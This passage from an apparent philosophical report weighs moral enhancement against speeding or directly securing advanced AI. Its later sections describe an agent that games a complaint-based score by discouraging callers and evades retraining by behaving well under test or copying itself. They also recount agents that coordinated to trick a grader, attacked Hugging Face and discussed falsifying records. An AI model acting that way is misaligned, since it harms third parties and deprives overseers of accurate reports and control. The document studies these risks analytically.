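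Haselager and Mecacci could keep premise 2 for rules that almost nobody disputes, such as the rule against bribery. For anything more contentious, designers need a way to keep their own moral views out of the device. They could let the user supply the values or build a device that gives no answers.

### An adviser that works from the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor takes its values from the user. They compare it to a phone app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby. The app collects information about the city, organises it by the user's criteria and displays the places that fit. If one of the criteria is animal welfare, the same procedure gives moral advice. An American project has already made an app that finds restaurants serving vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food.

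The program could first ask the official buying uniforms what she considers right in various situations, because few people could state a moral theory. From her answers, it would work out what she cares about and how much. It would then collect facts about each bidder, such as its price, factory inspections and emissions, and rank the bids by how well they fit her values, so that she sees the alternatives as well as the winner.

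A simple way to produce the ranking is to mark each firm out of ten on each criterion, multiply the marks by the weights she gives the criteria, and add up the results. In this invented example, three firms have bid, and one of them, Cedar, belongs to the official's brother-in-law.

| Firm | Price | Working conditions | Emissions | Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Total with weights of 30%, 50% and 20% |
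|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Birch | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Cedar | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Alder ranks first if price matters most to her, and Birch ranks first if working conditions do, so she still has to decide which matters more. In practice the city council should set the weights, since the money is public. But no set of weights puts Cedar first. If she had been leaning toward Cedar, she would now have to ask herself why. She could put it first only by adding family loyalty as a criterion, which she might be ashamed to do.

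Giubilini and Savulescu base much of the design of their artificial moral advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, has no personal stake or passions and is always consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor starts from the user's own principles, so its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". They accept this limitation out of respect for people's autonomy, but it means the program could help a bigot act on his bigotry as efficiently as it helps a vegetarian find a suitable meal.

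Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that such advisors leave the user too little to do. The user chooses her values at the start and accepts or rejects the advice at the end, but she need not understand how the advice follows from the values. If the program stopped working, she would decide no better than she did before using it. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that the program's questions and suggestions would educate her. That might happen with a user curious about the ranking, but a busy official would probably pick the firm at the top.

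### An assistant that only asks questions

Lara's alternative is a program called SocrAI, which develops a design he published with Jan Deckers. Like Socrates, it would question people about their views until they found the flaws themselves.

The official would begin with a tentative answer, perhaps that Cedar should win because it is a reliable local firm. The program would ask what evidence she has that Cedar is reliable, and what she means by "local" if the factory is overseas. It might ask whether she would accept the same argument from a colleague whose cousin owned Alder. It could also explain what the main ethical theories imply about the contract, and warn her if she was too tired or hungry to decide well. Virtual reality could show her a shift in the factory from a worker's point of view. Lara wants this to help the official understand how the worker thinks and feels, without pressing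 her to sympathise. She would reason and decide for herself, and Lara expects that with practice she would learn to reason well without the program.

SocrAI is supposed to be neutral between moral values and to insist only on good reasoning. One objection is that it would train people to argue cleverly for anything. Lara replies that many widely held moral positions would fail if people had to make them consistent, precise and true to the facts. He accepts that several incompatible positions would survive.

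Lara is not completely neutral, however. He says that moral reasons must give equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests, which an official who believed that family comes first would dispute. Without this requirement, she might pass every test of logic and still give the contract to her brother-in-law. The requirement seems worth keeping, but it commits SocrAI to a modest moral doctrine.

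A patient human teacher could ask the same questions, but Lara thinks the program would be available at any hour and could search far more information. He also thinks people might trust it more, since they expect machines to be free of many human weaknesses. But he concedes that it would appeal only to those who share, to some extent, Socrates' belief that an unexamined life is not worth living. An official who is happy to favour her relatives is unlikely to share that belief.

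### Help for people who already know what is right

Haselager and Mecacci say the problem is putting ethical rules into practice, yet these two designs mainly help people work out what to do. They would be little use to the ethics professor who orders steak against her own judgement, because an advisor would point her to a vegetarian dish she already knows about. Lara admits that SocrAI would not be very good at motivating people directly. He hopes that a convincing argument can arouse the desire to act on it, especially when people have reached the conclusion by their own effort, but the professor reached hers that way and still orders steak.

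Other devices act on behaviour more directly. Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, describes a display in Honda's hybrid cars that shows a plant growing or fading depending on how economically the person drives. Drivers who saw it changed their habits to use less fuel. Many such devices are nudges, which make one choice easier or more attractive without forbidding the others. Lara accepts nudges that prompt people to stop and think, but objects to those that exploit mental shortcuts to push people toward a particular choice, because they bypass their reasoning. An AI system could exploit these shortcuts very effectively by learning each user's weaknesses and constantly adjusting the options it displays.

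The more reasoning an aid leaves to the person, the less it seems to help with weakness of will, and aids that could overcome that weakness tend to bypass reasoning. One way around this trade-off is to let people choose their own restrictions in advance. Danaher and Sætra discuss the alcohol interlock, which stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. It removes the option of driving drunk, but the driver can choose to install it while sober. The professor could likewise tell her restaurant app to hide the steakhouses. The restriction would express her own judgement, so it would be hard to call it manipulation.

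This is probably the best use for a moral crutch, but it works only if the person wants help. If she doesn't, someone else has to impose the device, as courts do when they order drunk drivers to use an ignition interlock. The city could enforce an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule this way, by programming its purchasing system to lock officials out of any competition that a relative's firm has entered.

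### Whether moral aids need more capable AI

An interlock needs no AI, and a spreadsheet could rank the uniform bids once someone had gathered reliable facts about the factories. A Socratic assistant is much harder to build, because it has to interpret what a person means and detect flaws in her argument. In 2021 Lara placed his hopes in IBM's Project Debater, a system that debates complex issues with people, and in GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. He thought conversation with the virtual assistants of the time was slow and sometimes ineffective, because they missed much of what people leave unsaid.

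Chatbots have since become far better at conversation. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, say that large language models have renewed hope in moral enhancement. The companies that built these models were competing to build smarter commercial systems, a race that Haselager and Mecacci deplore. That race has probably done more to make a Socratic assistant possible than any research programme in moral enhancement.

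So a moral aid of this kind could not have replaced all AI capability work, but it could still be an alternative to further work. If existing models can already question people well, the next grant could pay for work that doesn't require a smarter model: designing the questions, protecting users' privacy and testing whether the conversations improve anyone's judgement or conduct. Haselager and Mecacci's proposal is more convincing as a claim that society should put more effort into using the intelligence it has already built.

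The overlap also creates a danger, because a program that understands a person's moral reasoning well enough to improve it could also manipulate her. Lara notes that Project Debater and GPT-3 were built to be persuasive, and that designers would have to redirect this ability toward helping users reason.

### What people might lose by handing over moral effort

Frank uses the term "moral offloading" for getting technology to do our moral work for us, much as we use a phone to keep track of appointments. She imagines a "moral Shangri-La" where people behave well with little effort. In it, a drug called Empathico keeps people from going numb when disasters have thousands of victims. Grocery shops put sustainable food at eye level. When a stressed office worker starts to write a gossip-filled email, her computer releases the smell of apple pie and suggests a yoga break.

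Moral struggle has mostly disappeared from this world, and Frank asks whether moral progress would disappear with it. Guilt about letting down a friend can make someone rethink her priorities. Distress can drive people to act, as when a nurse whose hospital prevents her from doing what is right becomes a whistleblower. Inner conflict can produce new ideas, such as strategies of nonviolent resistance, and keep people from assuming the world is already as good as it will get.

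Frank concludes that progress does not need struggle. A doctor whose computer reminds her to greet patients warmly can give more attention to harder questions, such as whether a patient with mild dementia is competent to refuse life-saving treatment. People who become more consistent in one area may also notice similar cases elsewhere. Frank thinks respect for the rights of gay people gradually led to greater acceptance of transgender people in this way.

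Her argument openly assumes that the devices get morality right, which is a reasonable way to isolate one question. But people often discover through moral struggle that the accepted rules are wrong. Unease about an instruction is some evidence against it, and a device that removed the unease would also take away that evidence.

Moral aids might also make people smug. After following the program's ranking, the official may conclude that she is fair and never ask whether poor families can afford the uniform. The program could list the factors its ranking leaves out, though people tend to skip such lists.

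Frank does not settle whether good conduct prompted by technology is virtuous or has moral worth. Aristotle held that a virtuous person chooses a good act knowingly and for its own sake, and Kant held that an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. Someone who gives to earthquake victims because of a pleasant smell seems to fail both tests. Frank suggests that devices could serve as training aids until good conduct becomes a habit, and that people could install them out of respect for duty. The donor's motive matters less to a funder who wants to prevent harm, since the victims need the money either way.

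The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a more practical worry, which she calls moral deskilling. As Landes and colleagues explain her reasoning, acting well takes careful attention to the details of each situation, which people learn through repeated practice. If devices solve their moral problems for them, they practice less and the skill gradually weakens. They might keep doing the right thing while the devices worked, but they would be helpless without them. Vallor thinks gaining other skills could not make up for this, because moral skill is valuable in itself.

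Landes and colleagues draw their evidence from other skills. People who constantly rely on satellite navigation, for example, become worse at finding their own way, but professional Go players improved after studying how AI programs play. The difference may be that the navigation users followed instructions, while the Go players studied the machine's moves to improve their own.

Landes and colleagues draw a similar distinction between deference and inspiration. If a man tells his friend that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points to the window, she sees the rain for herself. They think moral aids should work like pointing to the window, so they consider Socratic assistants the most promising design. Deskilling is therefore a strong objection to devices that only issue instructions, but a weaker one to devices that make people think. However, devices that make people think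 are slower to use, and people often buy devices to save time.

### Changing people from within or steering them from outside

In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Danaher fears that moral aids could damage democracy as well as individual skill. He defines an internal enhancement as one that directly improves the brain processes behind moral judgement or behaviour, as a drug that strengthened empathy might. An external enhancement changes something outside the brain, and he is thinking mainly of phone apps and wearable devices. He argues that if society pursues moral enhancement at all, it should give priority to internal methods.

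Danaher thinks a government that coerces people owes them a process they can understand and take part in, as well as good results. If legislators wore bracelets that shocked them until they voted the right way, the laws might improve, but nobody would understand them any better. Danaher sees a similar fault in algorithms that recommend what to do. Often even their engineers cannot explain a recommendation, and users grow complacent and lose the ability to judge for themselves. A drug that made legislators more sensitive to suffering could instead change what they noticed during a debate, which might permanently affect how they saw the world.

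Lara argues almost the opposite, that drugs and brain stimulation treat people as passive recipients because they change motives without going through reasoning. He cites patients who felt alienated from themselves after deep brain stimulation. Danaher answers this kind of worry by arguing that even if a drug works unconsciously, the person still makes the decision and may become more perceptive over time, while an automated device tends to take the decision away from them altogether.

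The risks that Danaher and Lara describe are real, but they depend more on how a technology works than on whether it is inside or outside the brain. Danaher grants that a book by the philosopher Peter Singer is external but improves moral reasoning by giving readers arguments. He would have no real objection to a digital assistant that did the same, and SocrAI is meant to work in much the same way. He doubts that many assistants will do this, because much of their appeal is that they save people the effort of thinking. A drug that made legislators more trusting would work inside the brain without giving them any reasons to trust.

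Internal methods also face a practical difficulty, which Agar illustrates with a pharaoh who wants to build a pyramid. The pharaoh could try to strengthen his workers with drugs and robotic limbs, or give them machines for cutting and hauling stone. The machines are the safer investment because they do not have to fit into a delicate human body. Danaher accepts that altering the brain is risky but says this does not prove that external methods are better overall.

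He is right about that, but a foundation with a grant to spend now cannot buy a drug that reliably makes legislators wiser. It could pay for a program like the one that ranks the uniform bids. If the city published the weights and each firm's marks, every losing bidder could check the arithmetic and challenge a mark that looked wrong, which they could not do if the official had made the decision in her head.

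## The case for advancing machine intelligence

Advocates of machine intelligence argue that humans are not yet clever enough. They point to diseases nobody can cure and dangers nobody knows how to control, and argue that a mind far more intelligent than ours would make faster progress on these than any number of morally enhanced people.

### Problems that a superintelligence could solve

Bostrom argued in 2003 that superintelligence might be the last invention humans need to make, because it would be better at inventing than they are. It could rewrite its own code and design better hardware for itself. Once the hardware existed, copying it would cost almost nothing, so there could soon be thousands of artificial researchers. He expected it to quickly develop any technology people can already foresee, including cures for ageing and disease, and weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power.

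His list also includes fine control of human mood, emotion and motivation. Persson and Savulescu need a technology of this kind for moral bioenhancement, and they admit that human scientists may not find it in time. Someone who agreed with them about human nature could therefore still put the money into machines and expect the machines to invent the treatment. (A government that wanted obedient citizens would find the same invention useful.)

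Bostrom also argued that the order in which technologies arrive matters. He thought that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks. A superintelligence that arrived before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, could help control them. If it arrived after them, humanity would have to survive both dangers in turn.

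Let s be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, and n the chance that nanotechnology causes one while no superintelligence exists to prevent it. Suppose that a superintelligence that turned out well would eliminate the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 1 − s if superintelligence comes first and (1 − n)(1 − s) if nanotechnology comes first. If both risks are 10%, the chances are 90% and 81%.

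This comparison assumes that s is the same in both cases, but a later superintelligence might be safer because researchers would have had longer to work on it. Suppose s were 20% now and would fall to 5% over several decades, during which nanotechnology posed a 10% risk. Waiting would then raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 85.5%. Bostrom recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but taking great care can mean building it later.

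### Problems that depend on cooperation

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (in *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, edited by Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann, 2026) argues that the promised benefits do not justify the risk. Problems such as climate change are hard partly because many people and organisations would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and there may be no such solution for a machine to find. Davis's *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence* (2015) similarly criticises Bostrom's picture of an almost omnipotent machine.

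The chapter also questions whether intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could rise far above us. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have abilities suited to their different lives, and a system that is fluent in language need not be good at science or politics. Some enthusiasts would nevertheless accept more climate damage now in the hope that AI will repair it later. The chapter cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued in 2024 for committing fully to data centres because the world would miss its climate goals anyway. It objects that this accepts a known harm for a benefit that may never come, or may come too late.

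The chapter's doubts about timing rely heavily on studies of older AI systems, and newer systems are much better at mathematics and programming. Its point about cooperation does not depend on timing. Persson and Savulescu likewise blame world hunger on a lack of will.

Intelligence can, however, reduce the amount of good will that a solution requires. A farmer who cares nothing about the climate won't pay extra for clean fuel, but she will buy an electric tractor if it costs less to run than her diesel one. If a machine designed such a tractor, she wouldn't need to care about the climate to switch. This doesn't work when someone wants the harm itself, or wants something he can get only by causing it. A ruler who means to seize his neighbour's territory can't do so without causing harm, and a more intelligent adviser might help him succeed.

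### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that anyone who wants to postpone superintelligence should count these deaths, because a superintelligence might have prevented many of them. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do.

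His simplest model supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching it now, as opposed to never, raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

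The average gain in lifespan also doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary. At a risk of 96%, the average person would gain 16 years, but this average combines a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years with a 96% chance of dying immediately. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. He therefore also gives versions of the model in which each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, which makes somewhat longer delays preferable.

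On many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, because he expects safety research to go fastest just after the builders have a finished system to study. The pause should be longer if the system keeps failing safety tests.

The model can also be used to work out how much safer a year's delay would have to make the launch. It assumes that everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. If the risk from launching now is 20%, a person has an 80% chance of surviving the launch. If the launch is a year away, she has only a 97.5% chance of living to see it, so the risk would have to fall below about 18% for the delay to improve her overall chances. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.76% of the world's population in a year, less than a third of the model's rate. At the actual rate,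 the delay would be worthwhile if the risk fell below about 19.4%. The model therefore overstates the harm of a short delay by a factor of about three.

A deeper objection is that these calculations count only people who are already alive. Bostrom deliberately chose this limit as one perspective among several, and he notes that even very long delays can be best if future generations count too and the delay lowers existential risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally gamble on a risk of a few percent, far below 97%. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the LessWrong forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which adding up years of life does not take into account.

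The comparison with surgery also fails because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who objected. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, so no single date would suit everybody. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects the whole push for faster development as abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

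A foundation would struggle to justify funding AI capability work by the lives lost to delay. Companies already spend vast sums on this work, so one more grant would bring superintelligence only slightly sooner. Even that could matter, because ending all death one hour sooner would save about 7,000 lives. But an extra one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone now alive would cause about 8,000 deaths on average. The case for speed therefore depends on whether hurrying adds even that much risk, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

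### Whether better reasoning leads to better goals

If ethics is partly a matter of reasoning, a superintelligence should be better at it than we are. Bostrom suggests that people unsure how to judge an outcome could ask the machine how they would judge it if they were more intelligent, had better memories and had thought about it for a very long time. The machine could also help work out what they meant by a badly worded request. Such an adviser would be far more useful than the moral aids Giubilini, Savulescu and Lara describe, provided its goal was to help.

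Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that good reasoning might itself lead a machine to good goals. He begins with Bostrom's example of a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. The instruction does not specify whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts even though it could not hold any paper, or whether an ordinary clip still counts if the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so a machine with a complex goal would have to work out for itself what the goal was.

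It is hard to see how a machine could revise its final goal. A machine built to make paperclips can learn that mining ore is useful by checking whether mining leads to more paperclips. But if it revises the paperclip goal itself, it seems to need some further goal to judge by, and that further goal would then have been its real one all along. Petersen answers that it could judge by coherence. People often start with a vague aim, such as happiness, and make it more definite by fitting it together with their other aims and with what they know about the world. He thinks a machine could specify its goals the same way.

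A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its future self. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street adapted from Derek Parfit. Hortense doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, although she minds it as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. To save a little on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen doubts that someone in such conflict with herself counts as a single agent.

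Software can split or copy itself, so there may be no sharp difference between its future self and its descendants. Petersen thinks a coherent machine would therefore treat its descendants as carrying on its own goals. By the same reasoning, a machine built to make paperclips would see itself as carrying on the goals of its designers, who presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Even if its designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her old boss at an office supply shop, the machine would see that her goals also grew out of other people's. It would end up looking for goals that fit together with everyone's, and Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

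Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's own future to the goals of its designers. A machine has a reason to preserve its present goal, because it is less likely to achieve that goal if it later stops pursuing it. This gives it no reason to adopt the goals of whoever came before it. A woman who discovers that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm can still become a dentist. Petersen could reply that she already has aims of her own, whereas the machine is still working out what its goal is and needs evidence. But that reply helps only if the machine treats its designers' wishes as the right evidence, and the designers would have to build it to do so.

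Coherence may not lead to kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula with perfectly consistent aims who wants to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen also admits that his argument does not cover simple goals. If programmers could specify the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, the machine would have nothing left to work out, and people would still be in serious trouble.

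He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. This is reasonable for an argument with so many steps, since six independent steps that each have an 80% chance of being correct would all be correct only 26% of the time. He thinks even 30% should significantly change how people allocate resources. In the invented foundation example, a grant for AI risk work prevented 0.5 units of harm and a grant for moral enhancement prevented 0.1. If there were a 30% chance that AI would have been safe anyway, the 0.5 would fall to 0.35, and AI risk work would still be the better choice.

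### Knowing what is right without pursuing it

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By "intelligence", Bostrom means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end. The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not establish how likely a superintelligence is to have bad goals.

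Suppose a company builds a superintelligent debt collector whose only goal is to recover as much money as possible. Someone asks it whether it would be wrong to frighten a widow into selling her house to pay a debt she does not owe. It answers that this would be cruel and dishonest, and explains why better than any philosopher could. It then frightens the widow anyway, and its understanding of honesty helps it predict that she will feel ashamed of owing money and will not ask anyone for advice. Its ethical judgment is correct, but its goal gives it no reason to care about being ethical.

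A moral realist might say that such a goal is itself irrational, just as it seems irrational to care about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. According to Petersen, Bostrom replies that an agent could lack this deeper kind of rationality and still be excellent at getting what it wants. The widow needs protection from a machine of this kind.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks that a superintelligence could have bad goals, but the view that intelligence brings goodness has some appeal. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Aaronson's most striking exception is the physicist Werner Heisenberg. This is weak evidence that intelligence produces moral insight, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their jobs.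 Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported Hitler enthusiastically. Even a strong pattern among humans would show little about machines, since clever humans usually start with ordinary human sympathies.

Bostrom did not expect intelligence to produce good motives. He wrote that the designers would have to specify the machine's original motives, and he proposed friendliness toward people as its top goal. He thought that a friendly machine would stay friendly, because someone who cares about you does not want to become a person who would hurt you. But a machine whose top goal was to make paperclips would protect that goal for the same reason, so a mistake in the original motives could be permanent.

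Davis disputes that giving a machine ethical behaviour is an especially difficult problem in AI research. If he is right, advocates of machine intelligence can meet Bostrom's condition with reasonable effort. But they still have to meet it, and present systems sometimes exceed their instructions. The hope that a superintelligence would reason well about ethics therefore supports capability work only if someone also solves the problem of its motives, including whose values it should serve. A superintelligence with the wrong motives might know the right answer to an ethical question but give whichever answer suited its plans.

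### Machines as worthy successors

Some writers think machines could be good enough to take humanity's place. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make a cautious version of this proposal. They would want humanoid robots to preserve part of what was valuable about human life, but only if a threat such as climate change or an incurable virus made human extinction unavoidable. The threat would have to develop slowly, because a sudden one such as nuclear war would leave no time to build many robots beyond those already prepared.

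Each robot could copy a particular person. It would receive that person's memories as stories, images and sounds, and an AI system would work out the person's character from their history. An algorithm would also select traits for all the robots to share, presumably including rationality and an aversion to harming others. These successors could therefore be morally better than we are. Lavazza and Vilaça admit that the robots might still become aggressive if they had to compete for energy.

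They think such robots would have some value even without consciousness. Their example is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who gives up a part she needs to help a sick girl. A robot could make this sacrifice without feeling anything. Unconscious successors might also restart biological life from chemicals and eventually bring back beings that do feel.

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, calls the proposal to build AI successors a form of insurance against human extinction. He raises the concern that the money might be better spent on avoiding extinction, partly through work on AI safety, though he grants that it would be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case. The proposal might also fail if AI caused the extinction, because a hostile superintelligence could stop people from building the successors. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a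 network of successors might be able to resist it. Erler answers that friendly machines capable of that should also be able to save humans.

Erler also asks how much a world without consciousness would be worth. He thinks few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant at chess or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. This seems right, and it greatly reduces the value of the insurance unless the robots are conscious.

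The philosopher Walter Glannon wrote another commentary on the proposal. Lavazza and Vilaça's reply, *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), cites Persson and Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future*, Pinker's history of violence and Lavazza's own work on moral bioenhancement through memory editing. The exchange thus seems to have returned to the possibility of improving humans instead of replacing them.

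Others have defended succession as desirable in itself. Erler traces the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. He suggested that people could see these machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

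The main reply is that gaining power does not show that a being is worth more. A machine, like a virus, could outcompete humanity without being kind or conscious. Better successors also would not need to replace anyone. Parents can be proud of their children without wanting to be forced out by them, and nobody thinks it is acceptable to kill a man because someone happier or kinder could live in his house.

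A believer in succession would also need to know whether the machines were conscious. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed testing a machine by asking it about ideas such as reincarnation and leaving one's body, to see whether it thinks of itself as more than a physical object. Lavazza and Vilaça observe that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. Since these models learn from human writing about souls and the afterlife, passing would not show that they feel anything.

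## The case for working directly on AI risk now

Whatever a superintelligence might do for people, it would need suitable motives to do it. Those who favour working directly on AI risk think nobody yet knows how to give a machine such motives reliably, and that companies may build very capable machines before anyone finds out. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems that surpass people at most intellectual work may arrive within years or decades.
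2. The aims of such a system may differ from what its builders intended.
3. A very capable system with the wrong aims might keep people from correcting it, so the mistake could be permanent.
4. Preventing this takes technical and political work, and people have to do much of that work before such systems exist.

The essayist Lukas Gloor expects smarter-than-human machines to be better than people at preserving themselves and their goals. He concludes that altruists should try to influence the machines' goals while they can. Vinding quotes this argument and answers it paragraph by paragraph in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*.

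Persson and Savulescu fear people who want to kill and people who don't care enough to prevent harm. The argument about AI doesn't depend on either kind of person, because a disaster could follow from an honest mistake, much as a bridge can collapse even though its engineer meant well.

### How well-meaning builders can train the wrong aim

Developers shape an AI system's aims through training rather than writing them out as a list of rules. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the system attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers therefore get behaviour that scores well, which may not be the behaviour they wanted.

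Suppose a charity trains an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to answer a helpline for people in debt. The staff want it to solve callers' problems, but they can't check what happens to every caller, so they count a case as a success if the caller doesn't complain within 30 days. One version of the agent helps 70 of every 100 callers and the other 30 complain, so it scores 70. A second version helps only 60, but it persuades another 35 that nothing can be done, and they give up without complaining. Only 5 callers complain, so it scores 95. Training favours the second version, although it helps fewer people.

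The staff might read some of the conversations and mark down any where the agent discourages a caller. This would work if they recognised discouragement every time, but if they caught only the clumsy cases, training would favour the kinds they missed.

Nobody in this story is greedy or cruel. Moral enhancement could help a little, since more conscientious staff might have checked more carefully. But staff can care about people in debt and still not know how to measure whether a debt problem is solved. They need better ways to find out what the agent is doing and why, and developing these is a goal of technical research on AI risk.

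The charity can still correct its mistake by switching the agent off and retraining it. Step 3 is about a system capable enough to stop that. If the agent really aimed to close cases without complaints, retraining would interfere with this aim. The agent would then have a reason to behave well during tests, or to keep a copy of itself where the staff couldn't reach it, just as Bostrom's paperclip machine would protect its goal. Besides a badly chosen score, this would require an agent that pursues the same aim outside training, knows that the staff mean to change that aim, and has the skill to prevent them. Step 3 is therefore a prediction about future systems, and the evidence for it is weaker than for step 2.

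### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks that a program would grade. It meant to keep the agents apart, and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to trick the grading program. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how that program worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

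According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway because they expected it to help the common effort. Like an ethics professor who thinks eating meat is wrong but still orders steak, they made a correct moral judgement but did not act on it.

The incident is good evidence for step 2, because OpenAI had not approved the attack and the agents were seeking a passing mark in ways their developers did not want. It is weaker evidence for step 3. The attack subsided within days as many of the agents' runs ended. The agents were also wrong about how the program marked them, so much of their effort was pointless. When they discussed falsifying records of their actions, their stated purpose was always to fool the program, not people.

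The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and mostly examined a single week. Their remit did not include how earlier training had produced the behaviour. METR, the nonprofit that employs two of them, later called for independent inquiries into such causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for those inquiries, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Until someone answers that last question, the helpline story is only a plausible explanation of the incident.

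Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay against AI companies' exaggerated claims, argue that the year's hacking incidents mainly reveal poor security. They think talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. They are right that OpenAI was responsible, and better isolation would probably have prevented the attack. But poor security explains how the agents got out, not why so many of them attacked another company once they could. People who work on AI risk also want better security, partly because they doubt it will hold against more capable systems.

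### How capable present systems are

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

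1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and h is 16 hours, the agent completes 80% of 4-hour tasks, half of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. These are lengths of human work, and the agent itself may finish much sooner.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth then exceeded the forecasts of people who follow it closely. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. By the time she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude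 Opus 4.6, and she thought her forecast already looked much too low.

That estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which showed that the test was running out of hard tasks. In May, METR added a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The number is also easy to overinterpret. The tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, which is unusual in ordinary jobs. The professionals had little background knowledge of each task, so they worked at the pace of a new employee. METR gives the example of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes averaged over tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't. Among tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

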